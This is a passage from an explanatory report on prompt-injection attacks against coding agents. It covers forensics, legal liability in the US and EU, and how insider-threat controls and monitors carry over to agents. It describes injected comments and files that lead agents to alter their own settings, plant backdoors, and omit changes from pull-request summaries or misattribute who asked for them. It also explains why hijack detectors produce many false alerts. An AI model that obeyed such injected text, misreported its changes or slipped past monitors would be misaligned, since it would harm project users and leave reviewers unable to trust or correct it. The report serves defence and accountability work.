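The file also contained instructions for Codex to change its own settings, which apply in every folder. If nobody had stopped the change, later sessions in unrelated projects would have loaded the attacker's program too. The transcripts of those sessions might not have included any reference to the Downloads folder, so an investigator would have had to notice the altered setting and then find the session that altered it.

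### The agent's own account of who asked

An agent's explanation of a malicious change, whether an investigator asks for it or reads it in the transcript, can be wrong about who caused the change. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where a developer tells an agent to apply a fix from a GitHub issue only if a maintainer recommended it. The paper shows that an outsider could write a comment that the model mistook for a maintainer's. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI were all vulnerable.

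By default, each agent asked the developer for approval before it ran a command. The reasoning it displayed wrongly but plausibly attributed the suggested fix to a maintainer. A developer who approved the command could later repeat this to investigators in good faith. GitHub recorded the correct author, so investigators should take the author's name from the code host rather than from the agent.

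In another of the team's attacks, the outsider's text led an agent to treat the code in a pull request as already examined, when it had read only the description. Here, too, a record from outside the model is better evidence. A log kept by the software that carries out the agent's tool calls would contain no request for the code.

A second model that checks the agent's behaviour may not find the cause either. Choi and colleagues tested one on 108 attacks in simulated office and banking tasks. It referred 14 of them to a human but correctly identified the injected data as the cause in only one. In the other 13 it gave unrelated reasons, which could have misled the reviewer. The tests used models from late 2025, and newer ones may make fewer such errors.

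Sometimes the attacker wants the agent to misreport its changes. NVIDIA describes an attack in which a compromised software library planted a file instructing the agent to add an unwanted delay to a program and leave the change out of its pull request summary. A reviewer who relied on the summary would miss the delay, though it would still be visible in a comparison of the old and new code.

### Delegation chains

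Attaching the requester's identity to the request can give more reliable evidence of who asked. RFC 8693, an internet standard published in 2020, describes how a program can exchange one access token for another to use on somebody's behalf. Suppose Dana starts a coding agent, and the agent gives a sub-agent the job of running tests. The sub-agent's new token can name Dana as the subject, the sub-agent as the current actor and the coding agent as the previous actor. A service that receives the token can log the whole chain.

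Dantuluri and Sundi include such a chain among eight requirements for a well-governed system. Each step must be cryptographically traceable to a person's grant of authority. They also require an audit log that reveals any tampering and links every privileged action to its chain. Their broker, which limits agents to narrow, short-lived tokens, logs the chain whenever an agent calls a tool.

Existing standards provide only part of what this tracing needs. Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine standards and related technologies with their own list of eight requirements, based on their reading of the specifications. Three, including RFC 8693, fully supported the traceable chain. Five partly supported the audit log, but none fully supported it.

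Agent software provided less support. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three frameworks for building agents, provided neither the chain nor the log by default. The paper gives the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools, partial credit for the chain, and rates its audit support as absent in one table and partial in another.

A complete chain would settle some disputes. It could show that Dana's agent acted on a task she had authorised, even if several sub-agents and a shared service account came between her and the change. In the invented case, however, the chain would only link Dana to Copilot, and the maintainers already knew about that link. It would not include the commenter, because the commenter granted no authority.

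### Horton

Capabilities, Hardy's remedy for confused deputies, make it harder to log who did what. Whoever holds a capability can use it, so a service can authorize a request without identifying who made it. An access control list requires the service to identify the requester first, so administrators can hold that requester responsible and revoke its access.

*Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems*, a 2007 workshop paper by Miller, Donnelley and Karp, answered this criticism with a protocol called Horton. In its example, Alice, Bob and Carol don't trust one another, and each contributes a program. Alice's program can use both of the others, and Alice wants it to send Bob's program a request that includes access to Carol's.

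If Alice passed her own access on to Bob, Carol would blame her for whatever Bob did with it. Under Horton, Alice's side requests that Carol's side create separate access for Bob. Carol's side labels the new access with Bob's identity and seals it so that only Bob can open it. Without the seal, Alice could use Bob's access herself and let Carol blame him.

Intermediary programs log who is responsible for each request. When Alice sends Bob a request, her intermediary records that Bob is responsible for serving it, and his records that Alice is responsible for making it. If Bob later abuses Carol's service, Carol can cut him off without affecting Alice. Nobody has to rewrite the original programs, because the intermediaries sit between them.

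Horton was built for systems in which capabilities are references between objects in running programs. Karp later remarked, in *A thought on principals* (Miller, Duke and Karp, 2025), that assigning responsibility is more direct when capabilities are certificates.

The protocol works with identities, and one person may have several. Carol has good reason to blame Bob and not Alice only if she believes they are different people. Investigators face the same doubt about throwaway GitHub accounts, including the one Dana might have created herself.

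Horton could record that Dana delegated repository access to a coding agent and that the agent used it. If a stranger's issue started the agent automatically, Horton could also identify the stranger, provided the project treated the new issue as a request and labelled the agent's access accordingly. But when Dana assigns the issue, the stranger makes no request. The agent fetches the stranger's comment as data, so Horton would log at most that the agent requested the comment from the code host, which supplied it.

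### Recording the influence of text

Delegation chains and Horton track requests and grants of authority, so neither records the influence of text that an agent merely read. Dantuluri and Sundi accept this limit for their own system. They say it covers what an agent may do and on whose authority, and they leave other systems to decide which data may influence which action.

A full transcript comes closer because it shows what the agent read before it acted. In the invented case, the agent had read twelve items, counting each comment, file and page. Any of them could have influenced the change, and the transcript doesn't show which one did.

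Provenance tracking doesn't narrow the list much either, since a model's output may depend on everything it has read. Choi and colleagues tested a strict form of it in the agent design CaMeL. It stopped all their attacks, but the agent completed 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for an agent without it. A team that only wanted evidence could log the provenance labels without blocking anything. This would avoid most of that loss and produce an often long list of possible sources.

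To find out which source mattered, investigators can run the session again without it. The influence of a text t on an action a can be written as:

- influence of t = P(a, with t) − P(a, without t)

Each P is the probability that the agent takes the action, and investigators estimate it from repeated runs. If the agent adds the unfamiliar server in 14 of 20 runs with the comment and in none of 20 without it, the estimated influence is 70 percentage points, which is strong evidence that the comment caused the action. AISI's researchers used a related method on Mythos 5, resuming its task with an edited summary of its earlier work.

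Removing one text at a time can mislead investigators. If the attacker recommended the server in two comments, either might be enough on its own, so removing just one would change little. The investigators would have to remove both to see the effect.

Such a test also requires a complete record of the session, including the agent's instructions, its tools and the original wording of everything it read. It needs the same version of the model, which the vendor may have withdrawn. With all of that, investigators can establish which text caused the change, but they still have to find out who was using the account that posted it.

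## Who is answerable for a change the agent made

After investigators learn who caused a malicious change, someone must still answer for it and bear the cost. An insider who planted the code can lose their job and go to prison. In August 2025, a US court sentenced Davis Lu, a software developer, to four years for planting code that locked his colleagues out when his employer disabled his account. A court can also punish a credential thief if the police find them.

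A team can switch off an agent and a vendor can retrain its model, but these are repairs rather than punishments, because an agent has no job or liberty to lose. Punishing one employee may also warn the others, but many agents would not remember a warning because they keep no memory of earlier sessions. Unless somebody catches the attacker, responsibility therefore falls on people who meant no harm. Hardy asked "Who is to blame?" about his compiler, and with a coding agent there are more parties who could be to blame.

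In the invented case of Dana, Copilot changed a library so that it sent uploads to an unfamiliar server, because a stranger's comment recommended it, and Dana approved the change. If users' private files leaked as a result, those who might be answerable are the commenter, Dana, the organisation that runs the library, and GitHub, which is both the agent's vendor and the platform that hosted the comment.

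### The attacker

Only the commenter wanted the harm, so the moral case is simple. But investigators may never trace the comment beyond a throwaway account. Even if they identify the commenter, it isn't certain that the commenter broke the main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

Two provisions of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act matter most here. One covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or exceeds the access they have, and so obtains information. The other covers anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Prosecutors can bring charges under the Act, and victims can sue.

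The Supreme Court narrowed the first provision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had searched a licence plate database in return for money. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because his job gave him access to the database. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that a person exceeds authorised access by taking data from areas that are off limits to them, such as restricted files, but not by looking at permitted data for a bad purpose. An insider who copies source code they are allowed to read doesn't commit this offence, though they may break other laws, such as those on trade secrets.

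| Attacker | Obtaining information without authorised access | Intentionally causing damage |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious insider | Only if they enter an area that is off limits to them | Yes, even with full access; a jury convicted Lu of this |
| Credential thief | Yes | Yes, if they damage code or data |
| Hijacker | Undecided | Undecided, but the stronger charge |

*Van Buren* compares access to a gate that is either up or down for a given person. Khanna's *Ignore Prior Instructions* points out that a hijacker doesn't go through any gate. The hijacker posts text where anyone may post, and the agent then opens the restricted file with its own valid permissions. Khanna concludes that an attack can succeed without anyone exceeding their authorised access.

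A prosecutor could reply that the agent is only a tool the hijacker used to get in. A federal appeals court considered a related argument in August 2026, after Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI assistant shops on Amazon's site for its users. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Judge Smith (2026) wrote in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", and that the user, rather than Perplexity, probably accesses Amazon's computers.

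Both sides could use this opinion in a hijacking case. The defence could point out that Perplexity sent the assistant instructions, and that the court did not regard this alone as access. The prosecution could answer that Perplexity's instructions served a user's request, while nobody with authority over the repository wanted what the hijacker asked for. It would also be odd to treat the maintainer as the one who accessed the secret, because the theft would then have no intruder. Smith left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself gains entry. The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, and Smith limited it to the facts before the court.

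Scholars have mostly written about a different kind of prompt injection, in which the user tricks the model. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that a user who tricks a chatbot into producing forbidden content gains access without authorisation by getting past a restriction in code. He compares this with SQL injection, which the legal scholar Orin Kerr regards as "unauthorized and illegal", but admits that a model's restrictions may be too weak to count as a real barrier. His longer article, *Hacking Generative AI* (2025), suggests ways to limit prosecution to serious cases.

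In one respect, SQL injection is more like hijacking an agent than tricking a chatbot. Someone who gets an agent to reveal an access token obtains stored data they had no right to see, as a database thief does, whereas a tricked chatbot may only generate new text. But a database thief sends commands to the victim's server, while a hijacker posts a comment and waits for the victim's agent to fetch it.

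The provision on damage avoids the question of access. Khanna doubts that ordinary language counts as a "program, information, code, or command", but an issue on GitHub is surely information. Khanna's other concern, that the hijacker's text causes damage only through the agent's decisions, is harder to dismiss. One precedent for harm at a distance is *United States v. Morris* (1991), cited in *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). The court upheld the conviction of a man whose program spread across university, government and military computers without further direction from him. But his program followed fixed instructions, whereas a model may ignore the instructions it reads.

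The CFAA defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems. A backdoor in a library fits that definition well, but copying a secret probably doesn't. A hijacker who only wants secrets therefore has a better defence until they use one, because logging in with a stolen token is ordinary unauthorised access, however they got it.

No court appears to have decided whether planting text for someone else's agent to read violates the CFAA. Smith found "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents, and Cohen and colleagues report that no court has addressed how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, by Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney, examines how the law applies to different types of prompt injection. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, calls it a "central unresolved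 question" whether extracting an AI system's confidential instructions by injection counts as trade secret misappropriation.

A test case may come soon, because in June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers. The order cannot extend the offence itself.

Khanna wants Congress to widen "exceeds authorized access" to cover cases where someone compels an authorised system to act outside its user's objectives. This would cover stolen secrets, but probably not false bug reports, where the agent still appears to be doing its job. The wording could also catch harmless conduct. For example, a maintainer who hides a line in a contribution guide asking AI agents to identify themselves is also steering other people's agents toward something their users never requested. Any such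 law would need to require intent to cause harm.

### The developer who started or approved the task

Dana assigned the issue, read the result and approved it. She was the last person who could have stopped the change. If reviewers in her position don't have to answer for changes they approve, they have less reason to read carefully.

The Linux kernel project has adopted this view. Its documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, with which contributors certify their right to submit the work. The person submitting a patch must review all AI-generated code, sign off in their own name and take "full responsibility for the contribution". It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* reports that the policy came out with Linux 7.0, and that AI-assisted patches should also carry an "Assisted-by" tag. Other projects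 have different rules; Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024.

Under the kernel's rule, every patch has a named person who can't simply blame the agent. That person must explain the patch and help repair it, and may lose the other developers' trust. But they don't necessarily have to pay for the damage. The sign-off certifies the code's origin and licensing, not its safety.

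The rule also assumes that a person submits the patch, so a bot like the one in Microsoft's case could not contribute until somebody had read and signed its work. That review may be more useful than having someone to blame afterwards.

Whether the developer is responsible depends largely on what she could have seen. The address of the unfamiliar server was in Dana's diff, and a careful reviewer would have asked about it. If the comment had led Copilot to weaken a security check in a plausible way, she might have missed the change even with reasonable care. Starting a task is weaker grounds for blame than approving the result, because the person who assigns the issue may not be able to see all of it.

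The reviewer's working conditions matter too. If her employer expects her to approve 30 agent pull requests a day, her approval of each one shows little more than that she followed orders. She should not be criminally liable in any case, because she intended no harm. In the Amazon case, Smith was reluctant to adopt a reading of the CFAA that could make ordinary users of an AI assistant criminals.

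### The organisation that set the permissions

The organisation let the agent read strangers' comments, and decided what it could change and who would review its work. It made those choices before any attack, when no attacker was rushing or deceiving it, and it benefits from the agent's work. It can also prevent a class of attacks by changing one setting, while Dana has to catch each bad change separately.

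An employer is generally liable for harm that employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. No established rule of this kind covers software, so a victim would probably have to show that the organisation itself set up the agent carelessly.

American courts sometimes judge carelessness with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution and

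- B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that making an agent's token read-only would cost $100 of somebody's time, and that without this step there is a 1% chance each year of a $50,000 loss. The expected loss is $500, so leaving the token as it was would be negligent. Giving up the agent might also prevent the loss, but if that cost $20,000 a year in extra work, the organisation would not be negligent for keeping it.

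Under the formula, restrictions that are easy to adopt are easier to justify than abandoning agents, but nobody has a good estimate of P. What the organisation knew also matters. The developers of Cline, a coding agent, were slow to respond to a warning about their own setup, and a team that had been warned would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

Khanna argues that anyone who deploys an agent should have a duty to take reasonable precautions against prompt injection. As a precedent, he cites a 2003 settlement between the US Federal Trade Commission and the clothing company Guess, which had failed to protect its customers from SQL injection. The analogy slightly favors victims, because prompt injection has no fix as reliable as the one for SQL injection.

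The CFAA also covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. Cohen and colleagues argue that this might make a company criminally liable if it turns off a powerful model's safeguards and leaves the model connected to outside networks. They had in mind tests in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems. The theory fits Dana's organisation poorly, because its agent had permission to work in the organisation's own repository.

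An organisation's best defence is that it followed the vendor's instructions, since the attacks by Isbarov and colleagues worked even on setups that vendors published. The organisation may also be two volunteers who earn nothing from their library. Most open-source licences supply the code "as is" and disclaim liability, and without that protection many volunteers would probably stop publishing.

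### The agent's vendor

The vendor is best placed to make the model itself harder to fool. It also chooses the default settings, knows more than its customers about how often attacks succeed, and can spread the cost of compensation across everyone who pays for the agent. If vendors bore some of the losses, they would have a stronger reason to make the defaults safe.

Vendors' contracts have tended to make the customer responsible. GitHub's 2023 terms for Copilot left customers with all responsibility for their code, including any suggestions they chose to use. That was reasonable when Copilot offered a few lines and a programmer decided whether to keep them. It is less reasonable when an agent runs a command or publishes a secret before anyone has read its output. A contract between GitHub and Dana's organisation also does not bind the library's users, who never agreed to it.

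The vendor can reply that it does not know what the customer has connected to the agent, and so does not know how much harm the agent could do if hijacked. It can add that no vendor could train a model to recognise every false bug report.

The Amazon ruling gives vendors limited reassurance. Smith did not decide whether Perplexity could avoid other claims, such as negligence, over its assistant's actions. Ropes & Gray warn that the result might differ for an agent that contacts outside systems without going through the user's device. Copilot's cloud agent runs on the code host's servers, so a vendor in that position could not rely on the same argument if a hijacked agent attacked someone else's system.

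In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look more closely at how vendors help their users. He suggests that the vendor would become the legally relevant actor past some point that nobody has yet defined.

### The platform

The platform carried the stranger's text to the agent. It also runs the accounts, issues the job tokens and decides how much of a comment a human reader can see. Sentry blocked one of Tenet's strings across its whole service, which shows how quickly a platform can act.

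Making platforms screen everything would be much harder. Nakibly and Babo found about one hidden attack per 3.3 million items on GitHub. A filter that wrongly flagged just 0.1% of harmless items would produce about 3,300 false alarms for each hidden attack. Many would presumably be security researchers' discussions of prompt injection.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also generally protects a site from liability for what its users post. That defence is weaker for a platform whose own agent read the comment and wrote the malicious code than for one that only displayed the comment. GitHub's position in Dana's case is therefore worse than that of a host whose customers bring their own agents.

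### European rules on unsafe software

Two recent European Union laws put more responsibility on companies that sell software. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements. Most of its obligations apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Severe incidents include those that could introduce malicious code into a product, so a manufacturer whose hijacked agent merged a backdoor might well have to report the incident.

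Manufacturers will also have to take care when they include other people's components, including open-source ones. A payroll company that builds Dana's library into its product must check the library. The main obligations don't apply to volunteers who make no money from their software. Regulators can fine manufacturers that break the rules, but the Act itself doesn't set up a way to compensate victims.

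The revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. An outsider's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, which matters a great deal when the outsider can't be found.

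The directive covers fewer losses than this suggests. Only individuals can claim, and only for losses such as injury, damage to property that isn't solely for professional use, or the destruction of personal data. If a malicious release erased somebody's family photos, that person might have a claim against a company that sold the software. The users in Dana's case probably would not, because their data was leaked rather than destroyed, and they would have to rely on data protection law. The directive exempts non-commercial open-source software, but not a company that builds it into a commercial product.

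### American proposals

The Trump administration favours lawsuits over new rules to keep AI safe. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt whether existing US law covers rogue agents. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflict over who pays.

Several members of Congress want to settle this by statute. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's call for new rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM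 Act concentrates on developers and would make it easier for third parties to sue them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The difference matters to a project that runs somebody else's model, because the project could count as an operator under the Hawley-Murphy bill.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a House Republican, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the Act's liability rules ambitious and considers it the strongest of three current bills on advanced AI. Most of the Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. When the sponsors published an outline in November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman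 Sara Jacobs, 2026) described civil penalties for violations and quoted Representative Don Beyer as still seeking input on the text.

Liability for a hijacked agent would depend largely on how a final law defined "unintended". Neither the vendor nor Dana intended Copilot to send files to a stranger's server, but the commenter did. If "unintended" means unintended by the vendor, the vendor would be liable for a successful injection. If it means unintended by anyone, the vendor would be liable when a model attacks outsiders on its own, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's test, but might not be when an agent is hijacked. The draft's reference to third parties is similarly unclear. The library's users would seem to qualify, but the organisation that chose the agent and set its permissions is the vendor's customer, so it might have to bear its own losses.

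## Which insider-threat controls work on agents

An organisation may have to answer for its agent's mistakes, and it may already have a programme for preventing harm by its own staff. CERT, the research group that studied unwitting insiders, sets out 22 practices for such programmes in the seventh edition of its *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), drawing on about 3,000 cases. The US government's catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, includes many of the same measures, such as personnel screening, separation of duties and least privilege.

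The CERT guide covers both malicious and unintentional harm, but it defines an insider as an individual, and most of its controls are based on assumptions about how people behave. A hijacked agent may not fit those assumptions.

| Control | What it assumes about people | Does this hold for a hijacked agent? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Only for text similar to the text in the tests | Carries over with changes |
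| Training | People remember a lesson and apply it to new cases | Partly; new wording may still work | Carries over with changes |
| Deterrence | People fear punishment and value their jobs | No | Fails |
| Behaviour monitoring | People have habits, and an attack departs from them | Fairly well for an agent with one narrow job, poorly for a general coding agent | Carries over with changes |
| Least privilege | Somebody can tell beforehand what access a job needs | Yes, and software can change the access for each task | Carries over |
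| Separation of duties | Two people rarely conspire | Not if agents that read the same text fill both roles | Carries over with changes |
| Two-person review | The second person reads carefully and judges independently | Only if that person has time, or a second model doesn't share the first one's errors | Carries over with changes |
| Removal of access | The threat leaves with the person | No; the attacker's text can hijack the next agent | Carries over with changes |

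### Screening staff and testing models

Employers check references and criminal records because they expect people to behave much as they did in the past. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is to test its model against prompt injection. Unlike recruiters, testers can run thousands of trials in the setup that the project will use, and the copy they deploy is identical to the one that passed.

However, a passed test is weak evidence about text that the model has not yet seen. Suppose testers try 300 different injections and none works. If real attacks were a random sample of the same kind of text, the testers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% would succeed. But attackers discard the texts that fail and send one that works. David C warns developers against relying on filters for known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an attack in endless ways. A fixed set of test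 injections has the same weakness. Tenet's fake error reports reportedly succeeded far more often than the injections in system cards.

Employers screen job candidates for existing habits or intentions, but a hijacker may not write the harmful text until after testers finish evaluating the agent.

Tests are still useful for comparing models. For example, the small model that obeyed some of the real attacks in Nakibly and Babo's replay is a poor choice for a job with an important token. The team should repeat its tests whenever the vendor updates the model or the project changes the agent's instructions or tools.

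### Training, deterrence and warning signs

The CERT guide recommends regular security training for the whole workforce. Vendors can train models too, which has made many injections less likely to succeed. A project that uses someone else's model usually can't retrain it, so it can only add warnings to the agent's instructions. Tenet's agents ran its code even when given such a warning.

A project may get more from training the people who work with the agent. They need to know that an issue can contain text they don't see, and that assigning it to an agent gives the issue's author some influence over the result.

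Deterrence fails on an agent because it has nothing to lose. The guide also recommends positive incentives, and reports that insiders misbehave less where staff feel their organisation supports them, but such incentives have no equivalent for an agent either. Deterrence still works on the people around the agent, including any employee who might stage a hijacking from a throwaway account.

Several of the guide's practices are meant to catch a motive early. Under them, managers respond to suspicious or disruptive behaviour from the hiring process onward, anticipate problems in the work environment and reduce stress. This can work when resentment builds over months in someone colleagues see every day. A hijacked agent shows no such warning signs, because it works normally until it reads the attacker's text and may act on that text seconds later. The attacker, who has the motive, is outside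 the organisation, where no manager can observe them.

A team has a better chance of noticing the attack itself. David C expects an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so he advises developers to log and investigate failed tool calls. Failed attempts, like hackerbot-claw's at awesome-go, can give a team some warning, unless the attacker rehearses on a private copy of the project.

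### Monitoring behaviour

A baseline is a model of what somebody normally does, such as which files they open, when they work and how much they download. Monitoring software flags new activity that differs greatly from the baseline. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) explains why this is difficult even with people. Each person's normal behaviour changes, so analysts who understand the organisation have to keep adjusting the model. A model that works at one company rarely works at another, because their roles and workflows differ.

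Coding agents make these problems worse. A programmer who opened 200 files in a minute would look like a thief, but an agent may do this whenever it searches for a function. Agents can also run at any hour. An agent may correct documentation in one session and rewrite a login page in the next, so its past sessions are a poor guide to the next one. A new version of the model can change the behavior of every agent on the same day. If an agent uses a developer's login, its activity becomes part of the developer's baseline, which makes it easier for a thief with that login to blend in.

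Some attacks don't change the agent's behaviour in ways a baseline would reveal. An agent that repairs an invented bug reads the issue, edits the relevant file and proposes a patch, as it would for a real bug.

Even when an attack does look unusual, false alarms can bury the real one. Let h be the share of sessions that attackers hijack, t the share of hijacked sessions that a detector flags, and f the share of normal sessions that it flags by mistake. The share of alerts that are correct, called precision, is:

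- precision = (h × t) / (h × t + (1 − h) × f)

Suppose, with invented rates, that a detector flags 80% of hijacked sessions and 20% of normal ones. If attackers hijack 20 of every 1,000 sessions, the detector produces 16 correct alerts and 196 false ones, or about 12 false alerts for each correct one. If they hijack one session in 1,000, the same detector produces about 250 false alerts for each correct one.

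Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured a similar effect on recorded agent sessions. Given one hijacked session and one normal session, one of their detectors scored the hijacked one higher about 88% of the time, a good result by the usual measure. But when 2% of sessions were attacks, it produced 12.2 false alerts for each correct one. That number ranged from roughly 8 to 25, depending on how many of the normal sessions were hard to tell from attacks. In the 11 earlier evaluations they audited, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, which hides the false-alert problem.

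Detectors trained on one set of sessions also did no better than chance on another, even though one detector was almost perfect when trained and tested within that second set. Once fewer than about half of the tool calls involved tools from the training data, the detectors that had been better became worse, but a change to the training method largely fixed this. Projects give their coding agents different tools, so a detector from one project may need retraining before it works in another.

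A monitor that used a language model transferred much better. It received the user's request and the agent's actions, and checked whether the latest action pursued a goal the user hadn't set. It didn't receive the text the agent had read, so an attacker's text could reach it only if the agent repeated that text in its actions. With an openly available model, the monitor would still have produced about nine false alerts for each correct one if 2% of sessions were attacks.

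The study covered email, banking, travel and other tasks as well as coding, so its figures may not match those for coding agents. Its attackers didn't adapt to the detectors, though a real attacker might.

Agents with one job are easier to monitor. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) used normal sessions to learn which tools an agent calls and in what order, for one agent that directs patients to hospital departments and another that handles company purchasing. Their system then flagged sessions that broke the order or made no sense, such as one that sent a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist. Its F1 score was 0.93 for the hospital agent and 0.96 for the purchasing agent. F1 reaches 1 only if a detector catches every abnormal session and raises no false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues counted about half of the test sessions as abnormal, so a hospital where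 attacks are rare could expect a much larger proportion of false alarms than these scores suggest.

An agent with one narrow task can be easier to monitor than a person in the same job. A receptionist who directs patients also answers email, covers for colleagues and looks things up, while the agent only directs patients. A bot that only labels issues needs very few tools, so a single attempt to read a secret justifies an alert.

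A team that knows its bot should never read secrets can remove its permission to read them. Monitoring is more useful when permissions can't be specific enough. For example, a bot may need permission to post comments, and a monitor can flag a comment that contains something resembling an access token.

### Least privilege and removal of access

Least privilege carries over well because it limits the damage from a misused account, whether the cause is malice, error or deception. It is also more practical for agents, since software can give an agent new permissions for each task, which an administrator couldn't do for an employee several times a day. At Ambient Code, for example, the reviewing agent had no permission to change files. A team can go further and reduce an agent's permissions after the agent reads a stranger's text.

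Employers remove a departing employee's access because that person may have a grievance or take information to a competitor. They have to plan this carefully, as Davis Lu's employer discovered. A team can switch off an agent without notice or risk of revenge, but it also has to remove the attacker's text and anything the agent stored.

A personnel department knows when an employee leaves, but there may be no record that a team has stopped checking its triage bot's work. The bot can still run whenever a stranger opens an issue, with the same permissions as before. Teams should list their agents and give each one an owner and an expiry date.

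### Who can approve an agent's pull request

Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. In software, one person usually writes a change and another approves it. A malicious programmer then has to deceive the reviewer or persuade them to join in, which is risky because it means asking a colleague to commit a crime.

A coding agent could undermine this arrangement if a developer assigned it a task and then approved the result alone. GitHub has a rule against this for its own agent. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when a repository requires approvals, GitHub does not count one from the person who asked Copilot for the pull request, so someone else must approve it. In effect, the rule treats the developer and the agent as one party. If Dana's library had required an approval, a second person would have had a chance to ask about the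 unfamiliar server.

The rule applies to pull requests that Copilot opens. An agent on a laptop normally works under the developer's name, and GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so a second person is needed there too, although that reviewer may not know that an agent wrote the code.

GitHub also requires a person to approve CI workflows before they run on Copilot's changes, as it does for outside contributors (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). Otherwise, malicious code could steal the workflows' secrets even if it were never merged. Administrators can turn this safeguard off to save time, but GitHub warns that doing so may let unreviewed code by Copilot gain write access to the repository.

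Since September 2026, the second reviewer can also be an AI. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a public preview of an option to count Copilot's approval toward the required number of approvals. The option is off by default, but administrators can turn it on for a whole organisation or a single repository, and can limit it to certain file paths. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they do a human reviewer's.

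Days earlier, GitHub (2026) had announced that Copilot could automatically review pull requests by bots, including Copilot's cloud agent. GitHub's announcement of the approval option lists no exception for code that Copilot wrote. A team that uses both features should therefore check whether Copilot can be the only approver of its own agent's work.

Limiting approvals to documentation may look like a safe compromise, but the hijacked triage bot that Microsoft described put its malicious markup in documentation.

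### How much people still review

A rule that requires a second person to approve a change helps only if that person reads it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output with AI. Ten months later, in April 2026, pull requests per developer had roughly doubled.

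The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled.

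These figures don't prove that reviewers stopped reading the code, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment. AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review than other changes by the same author in the same month. The extra volume seems to have reduced review of all code, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, which is reassuring about ordinary mistakes but is little evidence against sabotage. Developers revert a change when they notice it has broken something, and a well-made backdoor would not cause a problem they would notice.

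The company encouraged AI use and set no limit on spending, so other firms may see smaller changes. People also review little of agents' work in public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub repositories. About 61% received no review, and the paper's counts imply that people took part in reviewing only about 16%. More than a quarter of the human comments in those reviews were instructions to an agent, such as requests to fix something, rather than judgments of the code.

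In repositories with pull requests by both agents and people, a person reviewed about 30% of the agent-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. But among pull requests that were reviewed, people were the only reviewers of 25% of the human-written ones, compared with 8% of the agent-written ones.

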